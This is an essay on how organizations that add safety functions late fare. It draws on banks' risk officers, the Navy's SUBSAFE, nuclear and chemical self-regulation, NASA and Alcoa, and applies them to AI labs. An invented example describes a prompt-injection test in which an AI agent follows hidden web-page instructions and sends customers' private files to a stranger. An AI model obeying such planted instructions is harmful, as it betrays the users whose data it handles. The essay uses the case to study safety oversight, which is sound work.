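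An observer can check whether an office is decoupled by looking for decisions it changed. If a review process has approved forty releases without altering any, the lab may build its products carefully, or the reviewers may always give way. Drafts, postponed dates and written objections would help distinguish these explanations. Even a decoupled policy can become useful later, because an employee who wants it enforced can quote it, and managers may be embarrassed to say they never meant it.

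### Chief risk officers at American banks

The best-documented case of a function that was added late and may have made matters worse is the chief risk officer in banking. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) said the position "rarely existed a decade ago". After the accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to restrain corporate misconduct and excessive risk-taking, and many commercial banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. Like the safety offices that other industries created after accidents, the position was often new to companies with long-established habits.

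In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) studied the use of derivatives at 157 of the largest American banks. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. A bank can use them to protect itself against losses or to take on more risk. Pernell and colleagues focused on the newer, more complex kinds and found that banks with a chief risk officer expanded their holdings of these more than banks without one.

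Part of their explanation is that many risk officers arrived having learned to maximize risk-adjusted returns, which means earning as much as possible for the amount of risk taken. Suppose a bank may take up to 100 units of risk but normally takes 70. Someone trying to prevent a collapse would see the remaining 30 units as protection, but someone trying to maximize returns within the limit would see them as wasted. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that risk officers came to think "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders". They promoted derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the limit.

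This surprised sociologists who study regulation. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, explains that compliance specialists had usually gained influence by exaggerating the danger of government penalties, which led their employers to do more than the law required. Risk officers instead gained influence by presenting themselves as useful to shareholders. An earlier version of the research, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), says that risk officers sought to secure a role in managing shareholder value. This was a sensible way for newcomers without allies to become important, but it meant adopting the goal of the people whose risks they were supposed to control.

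Pernell and colleagues also suggest that appointing a risk officer made other managers less careful. They draw on research into moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. A trader who used to worry about unfamiliar contracts might assume that the risk officer would now check them. This could happen even if the risk officer were cautious and competent, so hiring a better one would not solve the problem. The other managers would have to remain answerable for the risks they took.

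The risk officers in the study were pursuing an objective that their profession and their employers regarded as sound. The study does not suggest that they wanted a disaster, so an article from the University of Toronto is misleading when it compares their appointment to making a pyromaniac the fire warden.

Reverse causation is a serious alternative, because a bank that has decided to trade complicated derivatives might appoint someone who understands them. American Banker's account fits this explanation, since it linked the rise of the position to bankers "entering new businesses" with unfamiliar hazards. Showing that the appointment came before the purchases does not fully rule this out, because the bank could have planned the purchases before making the appointment. Shareholder pressure for higher profits could also have led a bank both to modernize its risk management and to buy more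 derivatives.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner test. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board-level risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses these thresholds to compare banks that had to make changes with similar banks that did not. Because the law forced the changes, any difference between the groups is less likely to reflect the banks' own plans. The paper found no effect of either requirement on bank risk. The earlier study may still be right, since it covered a period when regulators were less watchful and the new derivatives were booming. But the result suggests that an appointment made to satisfy a rule may do little to raise or lower risk.

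*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) reached a more favourable result by scoring banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, rather than only on whether they had a chief risk officer. The score included whether the officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis traded fewer derivatives and had fewer bad loans when it came. Cautious banks may simply give their risk officers more standing, so this study does not prove that standing reduces risk either. Still, the results of all three studies are compatible if a bank can appoint a risk officer without giving that person much power to restrain anyone.

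A similar problem could arise at an AI lab that sets a limit on dangerous capabilities and hires a safety team to enforce it. If managers reward the team for releasing the most capable model that stays under the limit, the team has a reason to treat any safety margin as waste. Without that margin, an error in the limit or in the tests could lead the lab to release a dangerous model.

### An invented example: one hire in two labs

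Alder and Birch are imaginary AI labs, each three years old, with 200 employees and no safety staff. Both are about to launch an AI agent that can read a customer's files and browse the web. Both offer their first safety job to the same engineer, Ines, at the same salary. At Alder she would report to the head of product, and at Birch to a committee of the board.

Suppose she joins Alder. The head of product agreed the launch date with the sales team before she arrived, and she has six days to test its agent. She plants hidden instructions on web pages and runs the agent 200 times. In four runs, it follows the instructions and sends private files to a stranger. The measured failure rate is 2%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%.

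The head of product thinks the test is artificial and the true rate is probably near the bottom of that range. Ines thinks real attackers will write better instructions than hers. More testing might settle this, but there is no time before the launch. Her manager writes her performance review, controls her computing time, and reports to the chief executive on the team's behalf. The manager tells the chief executive that testing found a known issue and that a fix will follow. This is true, and Alder launches on schedule.

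Now suppose she joins Birch, where the board requires a written safety result from her before any agent launches. She runs the same test, gets the same four failures, and hears the same objections from the head of product. This time the uncertainty helps her, because the launch cannot go ahead until someone resolves it. She writes to the committee. The chief executive tells its chair, who has no technical training, that a delay could lose a large contract. After two days of argument, they agree to launch two weeks late with the agent's access to private files switched off.

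After the decision, several engineers blame Ines for the delay and stop inviting her to design discussions. She doesn't hear about the next model until it is nearly finished, whereas at Alder she would have sat beside the people building it. Birch's board can give her authority to stop a launch, but it meets only four times a year and cannot tell her what the engineers are doing.

The reporting line does not guarantee the result either. Alder's head of product might have delayed the launch himself if he had once dealt with a serious data leak, and Birch's directors could have overruled her if they had cared only about the contract. The reporting line determined who heard her evidence directly from her, and whether the lab would launch or wait while people disagreed.

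The effects continue after the dispute. Birch's planners add two weeks of testing to the next schedule to avoid another late surprise. Alder's engineers have seen that a problem found in testing didn't change the launch date, so they bring Ines the next model with four days left. By the time she resigns a year later, her job has become keeping a list of known issues and following up on fixes after launch, and Alder advertises for someone to do that.

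## How founding influence fades or is replaced

Alder's safety job shrank to keeping a list, but a merger, a new chief executive or a serious leak of customer files could give the lab a reason to rethink it. Imprinting theory allows for this, because an organization can go through several sensitive periods. *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) describes what can happen to the first imprint during a later sensitive period. It may survive, sometimes with a new function, or grow stronger as managers commit further to their chosen course. It may also decay after poor performance or a change of management, or combine with a newer imprint into something different from both.

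This list covers almost every possible history, from a company that never changes to one that changes completely, so the theory can be proved wrong only if someone predicts beforehand which outcome will occur. Favero and colleagues object that researchers often assume imprinting is at work and treat it as automatic. In their account, founders defend their view of the business while other members promote rival views, and a founding idea lasts as long as its defenders keep winning these disputes. Both sides retell the company's past to win support.

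Founders are more likely to get their way if they stay in charge or keep a large share of the company. Favero and colleagues cite one study in which founders had more influence after a stock listing if they stayed on as chief executive. Another linked the persistence of a company's first strategy to how much of the company its founding managers still owned. A stock listing might therefore do little to make an AI lab reconsider its early choices if its founders keep both the top job and most of the votes.

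### A supermarket whose founders left

The most detailed study of how a founding imprint changes is *Doing Good while Making Profit* (De Cuyper, 2016), which examines The People's Supermarket, a London grocery cooperative that opened in May 2010 to sell local food and bring a neighbourhood together. De Cuyper volunteered there for a year, usually about two days a week, and did 24 interviews with founders, managers, staff and members.

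The shop's three founders all left within a year. One saw it as a political project, another wanted to bring healthy food to the area, and the third wanted to prove that such a business could succeed on a high street. They borrowed the idea from a members-only food cooperative in Brooklyn but opened their shop to everyone, partly because British grant-makers cared about social inclusion.

They had called the shop a "social venture" without saying exactly what that meant, so it attracted people with different causes, including food waste, cooperative ownership and the local community. De Cuyper found that members first read their own motives into the shop, then argued for them at meetings until others shared them, and finally turned these shared motives into policies and routines. One member organized a week of fair-trade events. A committee toured London breweries and came back with a business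 case for selling their beer.

The need for money limited how far the members could follow the founders' ideals. Many members objected to selling cigarettes in a shop with ethical aims, and they argued about it repeatedly. The shop stocked tobacco and alcohol anyway because, the former chairman told De Cuyper, it needed the cash to survive.

The thesis emphasized the members, but the version published later, *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, gave more weight to the new leaders. In it, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) concluded that members reinforced the first imprint from below, and that the venture then went through a second round of imprinting, shaped by forces from above as well. They call the result a sedimented imprint, in which newer layers settle over older ones. The first imprint stayed, but its function and how it showed changed.

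A founding principle can become decoupled from a lab's work without anyone repealing it, which is easy to miss if one compares only documents. For example, an AI lab's founders might promise to stop work if their models become too dangerous. In the second year, researchers use the promise to decide which experiments to run. By the eighth, recruiters quote it to applicants, but nobody consults it before a launch. The promise no longer governs the work, although its wording has not changed. Conversely, engineers at a lab that began with a rule about shipping quickly might later apply the same rule to safety fixes.

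The supermarket's members probably had more influence than an AI lab's employees do. De Cuyper chose the supermarket as an extreme case because its founders left early, it had little hierarchy and its members could vote. Most lab employees cannot vote on which products to sell. They can still influence colleagues and threaten to resign, but a new safety team at a lab depends more on senior managers than the supermarket's beer committee did.

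### How long starting conditions matter

Estimating how long founding influence usually lasts requires evidence from more than one supermarket. In *Founding conditions and the survival of new firms*, Geroski, Mata and Portugal (2010) used statistics to examine whether the conditions in which a firm started still affect its chance of closing once its present conditions are taken into account.

Suppose two firms each have 50 employees and sell to the same customers this year, but one started with five people during a recession and the other with 40 during a boom. If only the present matters, they should be equally likely to close next year. If the first is still more likely to close, its founding still matters. Researchers can check whether the gap between such firms narrows as they age. Geroski and colleagues used a model that allowed founding effects to wear off. They found that founding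 conditions were important for whether firms closed, and that the effects could last for several years.

The gap between firms that started badly and other firms can narrow even if no firm changes. Firms with the worst start tend to close first, and those that remain may have had some hidden advantage all along, so a narrowing gap does not necessarily mean that firms have outgrown their origins. AI labs may not follow this pattern, because a lab that neglects safety may grow faster than its rivals instead of closing, and so remain in the comparison.

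The first employees may carry some of this influence. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) compared American start-ups that lost someone to premature death. Losing an employee who had joined in the first year reduced a firm's employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing someone who joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. They concluded that part of what makes a young firm work resides in its earliest staff.

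That result supports the idea of a founder effect, since later recruits did not fully replace the first ones. But it concerns size and revenue, so it doesn't show that the first employees' attitude to risk lasts just as long. If a founding culture depends on particular people, a lab could also lose much of it in a year of resignations.

### When the founder goes

Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that several earlier studies found companies changed strategy after their founders left, partly because the successors typically came from outside. The Stanford start-ups fitted this pattern. In all these cases, though, the wish for change may have come before the founder left.

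*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) avoided this problem by studying founders who died prematurely, since such deaths are mostly unrelated to a company's plans. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the study covered 33,000 American start-ups in census data from 1990 to 2015 and counted a firm as having changed if it moved to a new industry or location. It compared firms that had lost a founder with similar firms that had not.

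The firms that lost a founder became less likely to change, but the accounts that the two researchers' universities published differ on how much. Rice Business reports a drop of about 24% in the chance of a major change, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports about 50%. Both say the effect was stronger in a recession. Kim and Kim suggest that founders can bring together the people and money a change requires in a way that others cannot. The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the firm's industry, which suggests that such founders had also been holding some changes back.

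These results conflict with the Stanford figures less than they first seem to. A successor hired by the board to reorganize a company arrives with a plan and the authority to carry it out, whereas a sudden death may leave nobody with either. The studies also measured different outcomes. A firm's location can change independently of how it treats its employees or whether it has written formal procedures. Neither study measured safety practices.

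Kim and Kim's finding also makes it harder to interpret a pattern that outlasts the founder. If a lab still gives safety little weight two years after its founder has left, the founder's ideas may have become established, or the lab may simply have lost the only person who could have pushed through a reform. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the remaining managers tried to change anything and what stopped them.

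Replacing a founder can also help a company. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx studied start-ups whose venture capital investors brought in new leaders. These firms appeared to do worse in a simple comparison, but investors may replace founders mainly when a firm is already in trouble. To isolate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining a rival. These changes affected the supply of outside executives. Ewens and Marx found that replacing founders improved performance. A planned succession can therefore help even if a sudden loss makes change harder. But the investors wanted commercial success, and a board that wanted a stronger safety function would have to choose a successor for that purpose.

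A founder's influence over staff may even grow with time. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also studies founders' premature deaths and finds that more employees leave after a founder dies. The effect is larger in older and bigger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. The paper suggests that employees and founders gradually adapt to each other in their skills, relationships or culture.

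This evidence suggests that the founder of a lab that deferred safety can either hinder or help a later change. A founder who still thinks safety work can wait may delay it for years, with employees who have grown used to that view. If the founder changes their mind, they may be better able than anyone else to reorganize the lab, even if some employees resent the reversal.

### A rough rate of change

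The Stanford interviews also allow a rough estimate of how quickly founders' plans change. After about six years, 64.3% of founder-led firms and 23.6% of the others had kept all three parts of their employment plan. If the same share r of the firms that still have their original plan changes it each year, a share of (1 − r)⁶ will still have it after six years.

For the founder-led firms, solving (1 − r)⁶ = 0.643 gives an annual rate of change, r, of about 7%. For the others, solving (1 − r)⁶ = 0.236 gives about 21%. The half-life, or the time for half the firms to change, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r), which is roughly nine years under a founder and three years under a non-founder.

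These rates are only illustrative, because nobody recorded when each change happened. All the changes might have come in the first two years, after which the remaining plans could have been quite stable. The nine-year figure also extends beyond the typical firm's age of six years.

Another problem with the rate for non-founders is that their firms had spent some of those six years under a founder. If the founders left after three years, and firms changed their plans at the founder-led rate of 7% a year until then, about 80% would still have had their original plan when the successor arrived. For that share to fall to 23.6% three years later, about 33% of the remaining firms would have had to change plans each year, giving a half-life of less than two years. This estimate depends on the assumed departure date.

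Both rates may also be too low, because firms that changed their plans were more likely to fail, and some may have changed and closed before the interviewers arrived. On the other hand, a firm counted as changed if it altered just one of the three parts, so many "changed" firms had kept most of their founders' plan. The calculation mainly shows that many firms can still have their founding plan after six years, even if the chance of changing it each year is substantial. It cannot be used to predict when an AI lab will change its approach to safety.

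### Turning to safety and drifting back

A company may also change its priorities and then return to the old ones. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that drug companies turned towards safety after serious errors and later drifted back towards other goals.

This pattern is hard to explain by founding conditions alone, since the same company behaved differently at different times. It also suggests that even a severe accident may not permanently reform a company that started carelessly. This may be partly because safety work becomes harder to justify when it succeeds. After several years without a serious error, a manager has no recent one to cite when defending the safety budget. Employees who remember the last error leave, and their replacements know only the delays that the precautions cause.

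Some drift may be reasonable. A company that has just had a serious error may adopt burdensome precautions that prevent very little, and dropping those would be an improvement. To judge whether a company is becoming careless, an observer would need to know which precautions it dropped and what they had been preventing.

If AI labs behave similarly, the results of a safety check depend on when it is done. A lab that creates a safety team after an incident may look reformed six months later but much less so after four years without another incident. Labs that had safety staff from the start could also become less careful over time. It would be useful to compare labs that began safety work early with those that began late, after equally long periods without an incident. If the early starters kept more of their precautions, that would suggest their founding gave them a lasting advantage.

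### What departing staff take with them

People who leave a company can continue its founding culture at another, even if that culture fades at the original company. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), the sociologist Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms set up by lawyers who had left other firms. He found that founders from firms where women had held leading positions were more likely to promote women in their new firms than founders from firms where women had held subordinate positions.

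Phillips's finding is relevant to safety because it concerns who holds authority, which founders can reproduce without planning to. A lawyer who has never seen a woman run a department may not think of appointing one. By analogy, an engineer whose previous employer never let a safety reviewer stop a launch may not think of giving a reviewer that right, though Phillips did not study this case.

A new company's founding culture can come partly from its founders' former employers. *Cultural Spawning* (Ahn and Greve, 2025) examined how founders bring that culture to their start-ups. *How the Zebra Got Its Stripes* (Lee and Battilana, 2013) found signs that past workplaces also shaped the principles that founders of social ventures built into their new organizations, in a study of more than 700 founders.

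Some of the resemblance between a parent firm and its offspring may have other causes. Two law firms in the same valley recruit from the same universities and serve similar clients, so they might look alike even if no lawyer had ever moved between them. Founders may also have joined their old employer because they already shared its outlook. Comparing a new firm with its parent and with other local firms of the same kind can account for the shared environment, but only partly for the outlook founders already had.

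Founders copy a former employer largely because they know its methods and need a working company quickly. They often hire former colleagues, who expect to work as they did before. Each method the founders keep also makes it easier to keep the others. Investors may also prefer an arrangement they have seen succeed.

People who resign over how their employer makes decisions have a reason to decide things differently when they found their own organization, and the contrast helps them attract recruits with the same complaint. The People's Supermarket wasn't a spin-off, but its founders also used contrast, explaining their shop to the public by how it differed from the big chains. Among AI labs, Anthropic is the obvious case to examine, since its founders came from OpenAI.

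A spin-off can reject its parent's priorities and still copy its routines. For example, five engineers might leave a lab because it would not delay a launch for safety tests, and start a new lab where a safety lead can stop any release from the first day. They might also bring the old lab's release calendar, its bonus system, and its habit of announcing dates before testing begins. Each time the safety lead stopped a launch, her colleagues would then miss a date they had already promised and lose part of a bonus.

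## Older industries that strengthened safety after accidents

Safety staff faced pressure from launch dates long before AI labs existed. The US Navy's submarine yards, nuclear utilities, chemical companies, NASA, the aluminium producer Alcoa and the aircraft maker Boeing all strengthened their safety functions decades after forming their working habits, most of them after people had died. Comparing them can show which powers made a late safety function effective and how long the improvement lasted. The analogy with AI labs is limited because an AI system can cause harm that nobody traces back to the lab, whereas everyone knows when a submarine has sunk.

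### Submarines and the power to withhold a certificate

The US Navy had operated submarines for more than sixty years when it lost the USS Thresher, the first ship of a new class. The submarine sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of what happened.

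The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints. The yard did not test the rest because the testing was not supposed to delay the ship. At least one joint probably failed later and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

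Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and help them recover from flooding. A submarine needs a certificate before its sea trials and another approval before unrestricted operations. Certification depends on signed records of the design, materials, construction and testing. Without those records, Sullivan told Congress, the Navy has no basis for certifying a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

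By 2003, SUBSAFE divided responsibility between three independent offices. Programme managers managed cost, schedule and compliance. A separate technical authority set the safety requirements and decided whether to allow exceptions, so a programme manager who was behind schedule could not relax a requirement to catch up. A safety and quality office audited the work. The programme manager presented the evidence for certification with the other two offices present, and any of the three could stop the process until the problem was resolved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated a space shuttle disaster, called SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures" in its *Report Volume I* (2003).

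The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968. The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification and, according to Sullivan, probably sank for reasons the programme would not have prevented. A more recent account from NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships, still lists the Scorpion as the only loss since 1963.

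These totals overstate the improvement, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened before 1945, when submarines were cruder. The Navy lost three submarines in the roughly 18 years from 1945 through the sinking of the Thresher, then one in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. If the yearly risk had not changed, at least three of those four losses would still have fallen in the earlier period about 9% of the time. The earlier period also ends with the accident that prompted the reform, which makes it look worse than a period chosen at random. SUBSAFE probably helped, but the count of sinkings alone is weaker evidence of this than the totals suggest.

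The programme also weakened over time. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE, and in 1985, 22 years after the Thresher sank, it made the safety and quality office independent. The office's audits found faults, so the Navy's chief engineer appointed senior specialists to investigate further. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. Drug companies drifted in a similar way after serious errors, but the Navy looked for the drift and found it before losing a certified submarine.

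Annual training is one way the Navy keeps the 1963 loss of the submarine Thresher from being forgotten. Staff watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Engineers born long after the accident learn from this why the safety paperwork exists.

The Navy also provides a rough comparison between early and late safety programmes. Its nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, had a safety programme from its first nuclear-powered ship, the Nautilus. By 2003 it had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. SUBSAFE started late and also built a strong record, which suggests that a late start is not always a permanent handicap. But SUBSAFE borrowed some of its principles from Naval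 Reactors, a working model within the same organization, while an AI lab might have to look for one at a competitor.

### Nuclear utilities that inspect each other

American utilities had been running nuclear plants for about two decades when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already regulated them, but later that year they also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect each other. They did this partly to protect themselves, because the public would probably blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

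INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch operators respond to simulated emergencies, rate the plant from 1 to 5, and report to the utility's chief executive. If a utility doesn't respond to a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. The industry's mutual insurer receives the inspection reports, and a plant's results affect what its owner pays for insurance.

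INPO cannot legally shut down a reactor, and much of its influence comes from embarrassing executives in front of their peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a mandatory meeting for chief executives about plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired ones. An AI lab's chief executive might pay similar attention to a safety score if they had to discuss it in front of the heads of rival labs.

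The industry's performance improved greatly after 1980, as these figures from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) show:

| Measure | 1980 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant, for every 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | Close to 0 |
| Workers' combined radiation exposure per boiling-water reactor, in man-rem | 859 | 184 |
| Workers' combined radiation exposure per pressurized-water reactor, in man-rem | 417 | 124 |
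| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 54% | 70.3% |

Workplace accidents also fell by nearly 80%. Electricity output would have risen further if ten reactors had not stood idle throughout 1997.

It is unclear how much of this INPO caused. More than 40 plants opened after 1980, so the 1997 averages partly describe newer plants. The NRC also changed its methods, for example by stationing at least two inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a later report by the trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. Even an INPO executive, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), said the utilities' own teams deserved most of the credit.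 Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out.

The improvement has lasted for more than four decades. The NRC reports that significant reactor events have averaged close to zero a year for more than 25 years. There have still been serious lapses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been an INPO member all along, discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

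INPO now has to persuade companies that did not experience Three Mile Island to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework developed for larger reactors. Some of the rest said they might join, and many of them have not yet built anything. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If start-ups stay outside INPO while the regulator relies on the established companies' good record, the newest companies may face less scrutiny than the old ones.

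The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' penalties work best on companies that want to remain members. A utility that has belonged for forty years has managers who expect inspections and an insurer that reads the reports, while a start-up mainly sees membership as an expense. A similar institute for AI might therefore recruit labs more easily before they settle into their own ways of working, even if its first members had little to inspect.

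### Chemical companies without penalties

The chemical industry also tried to regulate itself, but with much weaker enforcement. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

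The codes specified what companies had to organize, but not what they had to achieve. For example, members had to work continually to reduce waste, but they set their own targets. They also assessed their own progress and reported it to the association each year. The association could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme's effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

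King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity so that a pound of food colouring would not count as much as a pound of a chemical weapon. They then estimated each facility's normal yearly emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level.

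Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size, starting emissions and several other differences. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the programme.

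The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself, to remove any lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. However, that comparison relied on the small number of companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. They studied only emissions, so the programme may still have improved emergency planning or reduced accidents at work.

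Responsible Care looks like a case of decoupling, since membership gave companies a good reputation whether or not they changed how they worked. King and Lenox suggest that it could even help poor performers hide, because outsiders found it harder to tell companies apart when they had all signed the same codes. INPO had fewer members and could call on a strong regulator, the NRC. It had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

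The association later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The 2000 study shows that a weak programme can attract enough criticism to make its sponsors strengthen it, though it cannot show whether the revised version reduced pollution.

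### NASA's safety office

NASA's safety engineers were respected in the agency's early years, but it did not give them lasting independence. In the early 1960s, its headquarters office for reliability and quality depended on the human spaceflight programme for money, and by 1963 the office had disappeared. In 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for Apollo 1, Congress required NASA to set up separate safety offices, though the programmes they oversaw still helped to pay for them.

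The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that managers had tolerated a known fault in a rocket seal and that NASA's safety system had been "silent". It recommended an independent safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office that July, but each of its spaceflight centres kept a separate safety organization that reported to the centre's director and got its funding from the programmes it oversaw.

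Reviewers repeatedly pointed out the problem. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, proposed funding safety work centrally, but NASA did not do so. In 1999 reviewers again found that the safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force noted that NASA had no truly independent safety function with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

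The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that three of the failings behind the Challenger disaster had returned: too little concern about equipment behaving unexpectedly, a safety programme that failed to raise concerns, and pressure to keep to the schedule. Foam had struck shuttles throughout the shuttle programme's 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance issue. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted photographs of the possible damage, but the managers in charge saw no need for them.

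Safety staff at NASA headquarters signed the certificate that said a shuttle was ready to fly. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they could either approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who usually had more information. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters, and so had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The shuttle programmes also bought safety services from the centres, which made the safety experts depend on the managers they were supposed to check.

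An AI lab could make the same mistake by requiring its safety lead to approve each release but giving the lead no computing time to test the model. Without those tests, the lead would have little basis for refusing approval.

The board's account also resembles imprinting. The board traced NASA's confident "can-do" culture to the race to the Moon in the 1960s, when the agency had generous funding and an urgent national purpose. The culture outlasted both. But the shuttle programme later lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade, while managers needed frequent flights to build the International Space Station. Those pressures might have led any organization to take more risks, whatever its founding culture.

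The shuttle's 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew were weak evidence that the reforms had worked, though they may have persuaded managers. NASA lost two of the first 113 shuttle flights, or about 1.8%. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been (1 − 0.018)⁸⁷, or about 21%. A lab that has released many models without a disaster could misread its record in the same way.

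The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the Columbia board had no confidence in relying "solely on renewed post-accident vigilance" for more than a few years. The board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, like the Navy's. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity, but the first shuttle to fly again, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. NASA retired the shuttles in 2011 after 22 more flights without another loss, too few to show how long its second reform would have lasted.

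### Alcoa and a new chief executive

Alcoa strengthened its safety practices without a disaster prompting it to. The company was almost a century old when Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987 and told surprised investors that his first priority was workers' safety. Its injury rate was already lower than the American average, but O'Neill wanted to reduce it to zero. He held senior managers personally accountable for injuries, requiring them to tell him quickly about serious ones and explain how they would prevent another.

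This policy worked through the company's ordinary hierarchy, so it did not depend on a new safety department winning arguments with production managers. A manager's prospects now depended partly on reporting injuries promptly. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive after learning that fumes had made workers ill at a Mexican plant and that the news had not reached headquarters. Because the executive had been successful in business, dismissing him was a credible signal that the rule applied to everyone.

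Alcoa's rate of injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by almost 90%, from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000, when O'Neill retired as chairman. Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, but by much less. Alcoa compiled its own figures, and a company can lower such a rate by giving injured people light duties instead of time off. But a drop that large is hard to explain by record-keeping alone, especially since O'Neill punished managers for hiding problems.

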